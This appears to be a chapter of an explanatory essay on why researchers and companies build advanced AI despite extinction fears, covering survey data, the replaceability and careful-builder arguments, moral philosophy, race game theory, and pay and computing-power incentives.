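AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about these questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in a journal in October 2025. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had all recently published in leading AI venues. The survey asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

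In that survey, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. The median estimate was 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 10% for an extremely good one.

AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. Asked directly about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of about 18%.

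The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a chance of at least 10%. The 2023 survey asked the question in three ways, and across all the answers combined, the share was about 47%.

Both surveys also asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. The 2023 survey asked them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so their answers were close to a judgement of benefits and risks, without the worry about rivals. That year, 39% wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower. In December 2024, 34% wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower, and the share who wanted it much slower had risen from 5% to 9%. In both years, more than 60% were happiest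 with the current speed or a higher one, even though many of them saw a real chance of disaster. The expected benefits therefore have considerable support among researchers, independent of the fear of a rival.

These figures have several limitations. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the survey probably under-represents those at frontier companies, who now publish less in the venues it drew on. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers are not necessarily good forecasters. All the answers predate the attack on Hugging Face and the calls to slow down that followed in September 2026. A poll that the news site Cybernews ran at the start of October 2026 found that 48.5% of researchers expected AI to be very or fairly good for humanity in the long run, while about 29% expected it to be bad. But the poll sampled 103 people, according to Playtech's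 Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and asked a different question, so it doesn't show that optimism has fallen since 2023.

Staff at the companies hold a similar mixture of views. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, opens by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", then asks the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

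### AI as humanity's successor

A small minority think that AI might replace humanity and that this could be good, though most people would call it a catastrophe. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. More recently, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

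The argument usually starts from the idea that people matter because of their intelligence, experiences or values, not the material they are made of. If machines could have more of these than people do, a future full of such machines might be better than one full of people. Similarly, parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and live differently.

But parents don't expect their children to push them aside, and billions of people alive now would have no say. Nobody knows whether an AI system experiences anything, either. If it doesn't, a universe full of brilliant machines would lack experience, which is what matters most. The AI Impacts surveys can't show how many researchers hold the successor view, because the questions are about the effects on humanity, and a researcher could rate an outcome terrible for humanity and still welcome it.

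Even someone who fully accepted the view would have little reason to hurry. If machine successors might last for millions of years, taking a few decades to find out whether they can be happy and what they would care about would be an almost negligible delay.

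## The argument that someone will build it anyway

The arithmetic of delay assumes that somebody is able to wait. Many builders of frontier AI think that nobody is, because a developer who stops only leaves the work to another. People use this belief in two different arguments. The no-difference argument is a defence of taking part:

1. If I don't help to build advanced AI, someone else will do my share.
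2. So my taking part makes no difference to what happens.
3. An act that makes no difference to what happens isn't wrong.
4. So I do nothing wrong by taking part.

The careful-builder argument turns the same belief into a reason to take part:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not I take part.
2. If I take part, the result is likely to be safer, because I would be more careful than the others.
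3. My taking part would not do enough harm in other ways to outweigh this.
4. I ought to do whatever has the best expected outcome.
5. So I ought to take part.

A researcher can't consistently defend her choice to build AI with both the no-difference argument, that she is replaceable, and the careful-builder argument, that the world is safer with her in the lab. The no-difference argument works only if her taking part changes nothing, so it fails if her presence makes the world safer.

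### Who has made the argument

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known statement of the no-difference argument when he left Google. He told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He called it an excuse, so he may not have thought it a good argument. He was also talking about work he had already done. McNicoll adds in *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton used to answer questions about the danger of AI by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's line about what is "technically sweet", but had stopped doing so.

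The excuse may also be less true of Hinton than of most people who use it. He kept working on neural networks through decades when most AI researchers had given up on them, so it might have taken years for someone else to do what he did.

Elon Musk has used the same belief to explain his motive for working on AI, without drawing any moral conclusion from it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him saying in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would probably be good for humanity, but said he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. This motive doesn't depend on his being more careful than anybody else.

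OpenAI's founders relied on the careful-builder argument. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which Internal Tech Emails reprints in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff could earn what they might at a start-up.

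Altman didn't explain in his message what was wrong with Google. Musk was more explicit in a 2016 email about DeepMind, which Google had bought. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. He worried about who would control AI at least as much as about accidents.

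The founders also planned some precautions. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* shows that Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to get people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company.

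Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they made a similar argument for starting another company. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic exists largely because it thinks safety research has to be done on frontier models, by an organisation that can work with them and put safety first. Anthropic restated the argument in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, a document it uses to train its models. It calls building a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet", because if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than leave it to others.

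The "if" in the constitution's sentence is easy to miss. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reported that Anthropic believes powerful AI is coming regardless, but the sentence only draws a conclusion from that assumption. Dario Amodei was firmer in an essay that same month. In a commentary on it, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi complains that Amodei said outright that others would go ahead regardless and ruled out doing much about it.

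By September 2026 Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, but he still used the careful-builder argument to explain why Anthropic builds AI at all. He wrote that not building it would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Three months earlier Anthropic had written that slowing the automation of AI research would be good but could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* quotes this as an example of circular logic.

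The "someone else" in these statements has changed from Google in 2015 to OpenAI and then to China. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that nobody mentioned China when OpenAI began, and suggests that China is more a justification than a motive. That may be true of some people, but Chinese companies were not close to the frontier in 2015 and are now, so others could have changed their reasons in response.

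### What remains open if AI is certain

The value of taking part depends on the counterfactual difference, which is

D = E[outcome if I take part] − E[outcome if I do not]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability. The no-difference argument needs D to be zero. The careful-builder argument needs it to be positive.

Certainty that somebody will build advanced AI doesn't make D zero. Everyone dies eventually, but when and how still matter, and few people would accept the certainty of death as a defence of murder. Similarly, even if AI is certain to arrive, when it arrives, who builds it and how safely they build it are still open questions.

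Even a one-day change in timing could matter a great deal. In the worked example of delay, which used invented numbers, the first year of waiting saved 80 million expected lives and lost 10 million. If those effects were spread evenly over the year, each day of delay would save about 190,000 lives on balance. With different numbers, each day might instead result in a net loss of lives. Whether one person leaving could change the timing by even a day is an empirical question.

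Who builds a more capable AI system affects who controls it. A nonprofit, an authoritarian government and a company that answers to shareholders might all build equally capable systems but use them very differently. Safety can also vary, since two developers could finish in the same month even if one had tested its system for a year and the other for a week.

An ordinary employee can more plausibly claim to be replaceable than a founder can. If she turns down an offer, the company will probably hire the next person on its list, who is likely to be nearly as good. The difference she makes by accepting depends on how much better she is than that person and on what each of them would have done elsewhere. In a September 2026 article in Down To Earth, the writer also expects companies to replace staff who resign over safety, but he concludes that governments need binding rules, not that staff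 may as well stay.

Even if someone else would take the job, that person might care less about safety or do the work differently. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that he was leaving a grant-maker to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He then wrote significant parts of their constitution. Someone else would presumably have written one without him, but it would have been different.

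A founder can't argue that someone else on the hiring list would have taken the job, because there was no vacancy until he created it. If Altman and Musk had not started OpenAI in 2015, no recruiter would have looked for two other people to start it. Some other company might have grown to rival Google, but that is much less certain than the prediction that someone will take a well-paid job.

### Whether making no difference is an excuse

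Even if a researcher really is replaceable, and D is zero, the no-difference argument still needs its third premise, that an act which changes nothing isn't wrong. Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) examines this premise. Glover observes that most people don't take the argument very seriously once they consider actual cases, but it is very hard to challenge if only the consequences of a choice matter.

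Glover separates the claim that someone else will do it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. His most famous example is about the second claim. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to have lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts about this. Each bowl contains a hundred baked beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Each can claim to have done no noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as they were the first week.

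Glover's answer is the Principle of Divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of that harm, even if nobody can notice a hundredth. By this principle, someone at a large AI company can't dismiss her contribution as too small to count. If a thousand engineers together add one percentage point to the chance that 8 billion people die, they add 80 million expected deaths, or 80,000 per engineer.

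But the principle doesn't settle cases where someone else would do the same harm. Suppose one bandit stays at home and a reserve steals the beans he would have stolen. The villagers lose as much food as if he had come, so someone who judges acts only by their consequences has no obvious objection to his going.

One possible objection is that people who got used to reasoning this way would talk themselves into all sorts of terrible behaviour on the grounds that it made no difference. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover discusses keeping the idea "esoteric", or known to only a few people. That would be difficult for AI developers, who have already made the argument in newspapers, court exhibits and company documents.

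Another objection is that the argument leaves out fairness. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) raises this objection against Glover, who assumes that an act matters only if it makes a difference to others. Someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong to take an unfair share even if doing so leaves nobody with less. Similarly, exposing people to a danger they never agreed to may wrong them, even if someone else was ready to expose them to the same danger.

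The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different reason for refusing in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). His character George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

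A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, should tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams thinks utilitarians reach this answer far too easily. They weigh George's deepest convictions as just one consideration among others, and the result depends mostly on what other people would do, whereas Williams thinks a person is specially responsible for what he himself does. He calls the utilitarian demand an attack on George's integrity, because if George had to abandon his convictions whenever someone worse was available, he would hardly have any convictions of his own.

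Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners only by shooting a twentieth, and all twenty will die if he refuses. Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot. A researcher who could greatly reduce the chance of human extinction by taking a job she hates might be more like Jim than George. Integrity also gives someone who doesn't object to the work no reason to refuse it, so Williams's argument can support one researcher's refusal without showing that her colleagues should leave.

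A difference in pace also weakens the comparison between George and the AI companies. George would do good by working slowly, but the careful-builder argument recommends being at the frontier, and a company that worked as reluctantly as George would soon fall behind.

Many people also think that a person can be complicit in a wrong without making any difference to it. If two people offer to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery, the one who drives it can't defend himself by saying that the other would have done it. He took part, so he shares responsibility for the robbery.

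Derek Parfit reached a related conclusion while still focusing on harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

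These views defeat the no-difference argument as a complete defence, but they don't show that building AI is wrong. An engineer can be complicit only in something wrong, and if the industry as a whole is doing something good, she shares the credit whether or not she was replaceable. Anthropic seems to accept this view of responsibility. It writes in its constitution that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but also that "we take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

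### Why both build when neither wants to

Each developer may be right that its rival will build, even if both would prefer that neither did. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to build. The table ranks the outcomes for each developer from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first in each pair.

| | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A abstains | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

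If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by abstaining. If B abstains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. A therefore does better by building no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 2 each, though they would each get 3 if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Individual employees can face similar incentives. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an OpenAI researcher who thinks AI will probably destroy the world. She reasons that OpenAI or Google will probably destroy it even if she leaves, so she may as well have the salary. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement treats this as only part of the explanation, since real people are rarely so calculating.

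The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that each developer's favourite outcome is to be the only builder. Altman's 2015 email suggests different preferences. He asked first whether anyone could stop AI, and proposed building it only after deciding that nobody could. A developer who really feared AI might like it best if nobody built it, and want to build only if others were going to:

| | B builds | B abstains |
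|---|---|---|
| A builds | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| A abstains | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

A's best choice is now to match B, so it depends on what A expects B to do. Let q be the probability A assigns to B building. Building is then worth 2q + 3(1 − q) to A, and abstaining is worth q + 4(1 − q), so building is better when q is more than a half.

The belief that someone will build it anyway can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each think the other will probably build, both build, and each can cite the other as proof of having been right, though the other may have acted out of the same fear. Neither would have built if each had been confident that the other would abstain, and that belief would also have proved correct.

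A little distrust is enough to produce this result if losing to the rival would be terrible. Suppose A scores the outcome in which only B builds at −5 instead of 1, perhaps because A expects it to lead to a dictatorship. Then A should build if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that B will. Musk's emails about Hassabis suggest this sort of fear.

The self-fulfilling belief explains only part of why developers build. Some would build even if they expected everyone else to stop, because they want the profits or expect AI to be safe. Google, for example, had commercial reasons to develop AI before OpenAI existed. If even one capable rival would build regardless, then q, the probability that someone else builds, is close to 1 for every other developer, and a cautious developer who abstains gets the worst outcome. The objection that the belief makes itself true is therefore strong only if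 every capable developer is reluctant to build.

The two tables also call for different remedies. Reluctant builders mostly need reassurance, such as inspections that let each of them see that the others have stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance makes no difference, because a developer who is sure that its rival will abstain still does better by building. Deterring it would take a penalty of more than 1 on the table's scale, or more than 2 if inspectors caught only half of the violations. Down To Earth's article mentions the fear that somebody would secretly break an agreement to slow down, which is a problem in both games.

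### Whether a careful entrant makes AI safer

The careful-builder argument can withstand most of these objections because it doesn't excuse building AI on the grounds that someone else would build it anyway. It depends on the builder being more careful than its rivals and doing little other harm by joining them.

Plenty of rival labs claim to be the responsible one. Amodei described Anthropic as a "most responsible player" in a CNN interview in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Herbst (2026) writes in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* that none of the chief executives trusts the others and that each "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a guide for people considering such jobs, warns that the case for making one's own lab more powerful can't be true for all labs at once.

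One company could still be right that it is more careful than the others, even if others are wrong to say the same. But the founders' confidence is poor evidence, because founders who are wrong are confident too. Jacob Coxon did three years of research on training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could compare the two better than most people. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", in a post reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). This is one person's judgement, and it doesn't rule out that one of the two is more careful than the other, which is all that the careful-builder argument requires.

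Even a developer that really is more careful than its rivals can make things worse by adding to the competition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the existing leader would build advanced AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A more careful company, whose own system would carry a 10% risk, enters the field and has a 30% chance of finishing first. This lowers the overall risk by 3 points, which is 30% of the 10-point difference between the two companies. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds 5 points to the risk, whoever wins, the overall risk rises from 20% to 22%.

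In general, entering makes AI safer only if

p × (r − c) > h

where p is the entrant's chance of finishing first, r is the rival's risk, c is the entrant's own risk, and h is the risk that the extra competition adds. Founders have reason to be optimistic about every term. If the entrant's real advantage were 2 points instead of 10, then its entry would do only 0.6 points of good, and even a small increase in haste would cancel that out.

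Critics of the companies think h has been large. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that without trust in its leaders, Anthropic is only "adding another player to an AI arms race". It also claims that people worried about AI safety played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, says founders created OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. This account oversimplifies the history, but none of the newcomers drove out the company its founders were worried about, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now share the lead.

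The world would not necessarily be safer if OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed. Google might have moved more slowly without them, but it might also have had a near-monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which is what Musk said he feared. A new competitor makes it harder for one company to control AI but also encourages all of them to hurry, so whether it does good overall depends partly on which danger is worse.

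Anthropic recognised from the start that its work could hurry other developers. In 2023, it wrote that it must avoid letting research motivated by safety speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy the model only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

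This restraint was real and probably lost the company some early customers, but it meant following the public frontier and trying not to push it forward. Anthropic's models were at or near the top of the main indexes in November 2026, so that policy can no longer be what keeps h small. The company would now have to argue that its advantage in safety is worth the competition it creates, or that it slows its rivals down in some other way.

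### Influence over rivals and rules

Builders often reply that a leading company can change how the whole industry behaves. In the formula, a careful entrant might lower r, its rivals' risk, as well as posing a lower risk itself. Anthropic says in its constitution that it wants commercial success partly because it expects this to increase its influence on policy and industry norms. Amodei calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

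This idea goes back to OpenAI's beginnings. In June 2015, Altman advised Musk to wait until their lab was under way before releasing a letter about regulation. Altman suggested then presenting it as something he had been thinking about "now that we are doing this", and suspected that more people would support it by then. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

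The events of September 2026 are some of the best evidence that the idea can work. Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. A professor could have proposed this too, but only a frontier company could be the first to let evaluators in. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for anyone else, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis called Amodei's essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own plan for a standards body. Business Standard reports that this body would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

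Letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down, though. The other two steps in Amodei's plan are an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Umoh (2026) notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits depend on the whole industry, not on Anthropic alone. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that labs can slow down without anyone's approval if they want to. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Amodei answers that the companies would need a waiver from competition law, because courts might treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion.

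Both have a point. Competition law is a real obstacle to an agreement between companies, but it doesn't prevent one company from slowing down by itself. The outcome in the bottom left cell of the payoff tables, where A abstains and B builds, discourages that. This outcome also shows a problem with building for the sake of influence. If a company's influence comes from being at the frontier, it would lose some of that influence by slowing down alone, so it always has a reason to postpone doing so.

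People can also gain influence by leaving. Umoh compares employees' choice to the one the economist Albert Hirschman described between "exit" and "voice", in which members of a failing institution can leave or try to change it from within. Coxon's resignation post had nearly 150 million views, and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Amodei published his essay a few days after the post, but he attributes his change of mind to AI's growing part in building its successors and to the attack on Hugging Face, so it isn't clear how much Coxon influenced him. Fewer people would have listened to Coxon if he had never worked at a frontier company.

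Olson describes Anthropic's reasoning as "unfalsifiable", and a bet on influence becomes so if every success counts in its favour and every failure is taken as proof that the careful company needs more power. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance what would show that the bet had failed. Anthropic did some of this in 2023, when it described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. In that scenario, its role would be to gather evidence of the danger, raise the alarm and help to stop others from building such systems. It said it should act as though it might be in that scenario until it had good evidence otherwise. A company with much to lose by stopping is badly placed to judge that evidence alone, which is another reason to let outside evaluators see it.

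## Pay, computing power and joint academic and industry posts

A researcher might love mathematics, hope to cure diseases and expect somebody to build AI with or without her, yet still work wherever the salary is highest and she gets the most computing power. On this view, who works on capable systems depends more on institutions than on ideals, because companies and universities decide what to reward, and people with very different ideals respond similarly to the same rewards.

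Geoffrey Hinton's career gives this view some support. He believed in neural networks for decades as a professor. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a large network. The next year Google bought the start-up that came out of his laboratory, and all three went to work there. Neural networks had become more commercially valuable by then, while Hinton's opinion of them had hardly changed.

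### Salaries and equity

The best evidence on pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. The study linked publication databases to US Census Bureau records, which cover earnings and employers but not papers. Publication databases alone contain no salaries, and researchers who join a company and stop publishing disappear from them.

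They took authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large index of research papers. For each author, they searched for people with that name who lived within 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates, so they looked for one who had worked at the institution within two years of the paper's publication. The method matched 63% of the author entries. They counted a person as an AI researcher if the field that person had published in most was AI or a related subject, such as computer vision or data science.

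By this count, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% did in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, and a person counts as a researcher from their first paper onwards, even if they never write another. The 68% therefore includes many people who have no connection to frontier AI.

Pay in industry rose much faster than pay in universities, especially at the top. The table gives annual earnings in 2015 dollars.

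| AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, 99th percentile | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Universities, 99th percentile | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, 90th percentile | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Universities, 90th percentile | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The pay gap at the 99th percentile grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The change affected far more than a few stars, since university pay at the 90th percentile was almost exactly what it had been twenty years before. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, partly because the growing field took in more PhD students and temporary teachers, who earn less.

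As pay in industry rose, the share of academic AI researchers who moved there each year grew from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. In 2021 it was 6.6% for those under 40 and 1.1% for everyone else. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After that, younger researchers moved more often to large, long-established companies, but no more often to smaller or newer ones.

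To see what happens after a move, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with people of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. A comparison with people who stayed put would have been less fair, because anyone who changes jobs may be unusually ambitious or unusually unhappy. Three years after the move, and relative to the comparison group, those who had gone to industry

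- were 30 percentage points less likely to publish in a given year, and published about 65% fewer papers;
- were 6 percentage points more likely to receive a patent, and received 530% more patents;
- had seen their earnings grow by 63% more. The same comparison for scientists in all fields gives 23%.

The percentage rise in patents is large partly because the starting number was so low. Before they moved, these researchers averaged 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years. An increase of 530% takes that to about 0.38, a little more than one every three years. They had averaged 2.1 papers a year, and a fall of 65% leaves about 0.7. On these averages, a researcher published roughly four fewer papers for each extra patent. Companies keep much of their research secret without patenting it, so these figures can't show whether people did less research after they moved.

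Two years before the move, people who left universities for industry had earned about 37% less than the comparison group, perhaps because more of them were junior. The 63% relative gain roughly closed that gap. These are simple averages that don't adjust for age or field, but they suggest that many young researchers who went to industry reached a professor's pay sooner rather than far exceeding it.

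The study has several other limits. Its data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before companies began to offer a few stars far larger packages. People also choose to move, and someone may leave because she has tired of writing papers, so her output would have fallen anyway. The two groups had followed similar paths before the moves, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. The comparison includes only people who stayed in industry for several years. Akcigit and colleagues released the study as a working paper, without peer review.

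The earnings records also omit freelance consulting, unexercised stock options, and gains on shares that people hold. Shares are a large part of many AI researchers' pay. Companies usually hand them over in instalments across several years, so an employee who leaves early gives up the rest. A researcher who begins to doubt that her work is safe therefore has a financial reason to stay and to hope that her doubts are wrong.

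### Computing power, data and colleagues

Computing power may matter most to researchers who care only about their research problem, even though they are the least swayed by a high salary. Suppose an experiment needs 1,000 chip-months, meaning the work of 1,000 chips for a month. A professor with 8 chips would need more than ten years, and the question would be out of date long before she had an answer. A company with 10,000 chips could finish in about three days, if the work divided perfectly among them. The company's researcher could also rerun the experiment the next week if it went wrong.

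Anima Anandkumar described this attraction in a 2022 interview with Carnegie Council. She was then a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and a director of machine-learning research at NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. She said much of the behaviour she wanted to study "only emerges at scale". One of her projects was to approximate slow scientific calculations with AI. She roughly estimated that simulating the next ten years of the Earth's climate at one-kilometre resolution, with the models of the time, would take 100 billion times the computing power that existed.

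Anandkumar shared several motives with other AI builders. She had been curious since childhood about how her own mind reached its answers, and she hoped that better climate models would lead to better policy. She could have pursued both interests without joining a company, but they gave her reason to want access to a company's chips.

The same employers offer both chips and money, so it is hard to tell how many researchers move for each. Akcigit and colleagues think large companies gained most after 2017 because they already had the data and hardware that transformers needed. Young researchers' moves fit that explanation, since start-ups rarely owned big data centres, but large companies could also pay more.

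A good test would be to give some university groups, chosen at random, a company's computing power without its salaries, then count how many of their members left. If departures fell sharply, computing power was the main reason people had been leaving. Anandkumar supports a National AI Research Resource, which would similarly provide American academics with publicly funded computing. It wouldn't be a reliable test, because its managers would probably give the computing power to the strongest applicants, who also get the best offers from industry.

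Companies also have data that universities can't collect, such as records of how millions of people use a product. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on how computers process language, lists access to large private datasets and expensive materials among the legitimate reasons for academics to work with companies.

Each good researcher who joins an institution makes it more attractive to others. When Hinton went to Google with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, Google became a better place to study neural networks and the University of Toronto lost three good colleagues, so the next researcher choosing between the two had another reason to choose Google. A small initial advantage in pay or chips can therefore lead to a large difference in where people work, even if most of those who move later do so to work with their peers.

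### Publication and status

Academics build their careers on publications, and companies also use them to decide whom to hire. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tracked about 150,000 computer scientists using their papers and online professional profiles. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 26% were in tenure-track jobs (posts that can lead to a permanent professorship) three years later, and 5% worked for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 15% and 11%. Graduates with more papers at AI conferences were more likely to join one of the six companies, while those with more papers in other areas of computer science were more likely to take academic jobs.

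That pattern might only mean that people who want to work at Google choose to write about AI. To test this, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes the papers it rejects as well as those it accepts, along with the reviewers' scores. Luck plays a large part in acceptance decisions. When another leading conference, NeurIPS, had papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected about 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

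The economists compared authors whose first submission to ICLR was accepted with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and careers. None of these authors had worked for the six companies in the previous year. Acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of the six by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a PhD), the increase reached 9.4 points by the third year.

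This is better evidence for the institutional view than the trends in pay, because an editor's decision to accept a paper changed where some authors worked without making them more curious or more hopeful about medicine. The effect is only a few points, so for most authors the decision made no difference to whether they joined one of these companies. The comparison also can't account for differences that the scores and career histories didn't capture, and the six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

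Companies may be wrong to rely so heavily on papers when hiring. The economist Boudou points out that if academic success is a poor predictor of success in industry, companies will pay high wages to people with strong academic records but limited potential in their new jobs.

Five years after people joined one of the six companies, their publication output had fallen by about 57% relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track jobs. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. But their relative chance of writing an AI paper in the most-cited 10% rose. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) likewise finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more, though they are also more insular and favour recent work.

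Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year because researchers choose the six companies over academic posts. They warn that the true number could be higher or lower, depending on how much these people would have published if they had stayed in academia. The estimate may also be too high because universities have a limited number of tenure-track jobs. If everyone at the six companies had applied for one, many would have been turned down or would have displaced someone who now publishes.

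Status inside a company is harder to measure than pay or citations. Job titles confer some status. In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, graduates with more AI papers were more likely to become research scientists and less likely to become engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic blur this distinction by giving many researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". Where people share a title, their standing may depend on how many chips they can use and whether their work goes into the next flagship model.

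If so, status draws people towards the most capable systems even when they would earn the same elsewhere in the company. It also ties them to their employer, because researchers whose best work is secret can't easily prove its quality to outsiders, as a professor can with her published papers.

### How joint appointments work

Some researchers hold posts at both a university and a company, an arrangement called a joint appointment. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, became the first director of Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013 but remained a part-time professor at New York University. He worked at both until the end of 2025, when he left the company, by then called Meta, to found a start-up.

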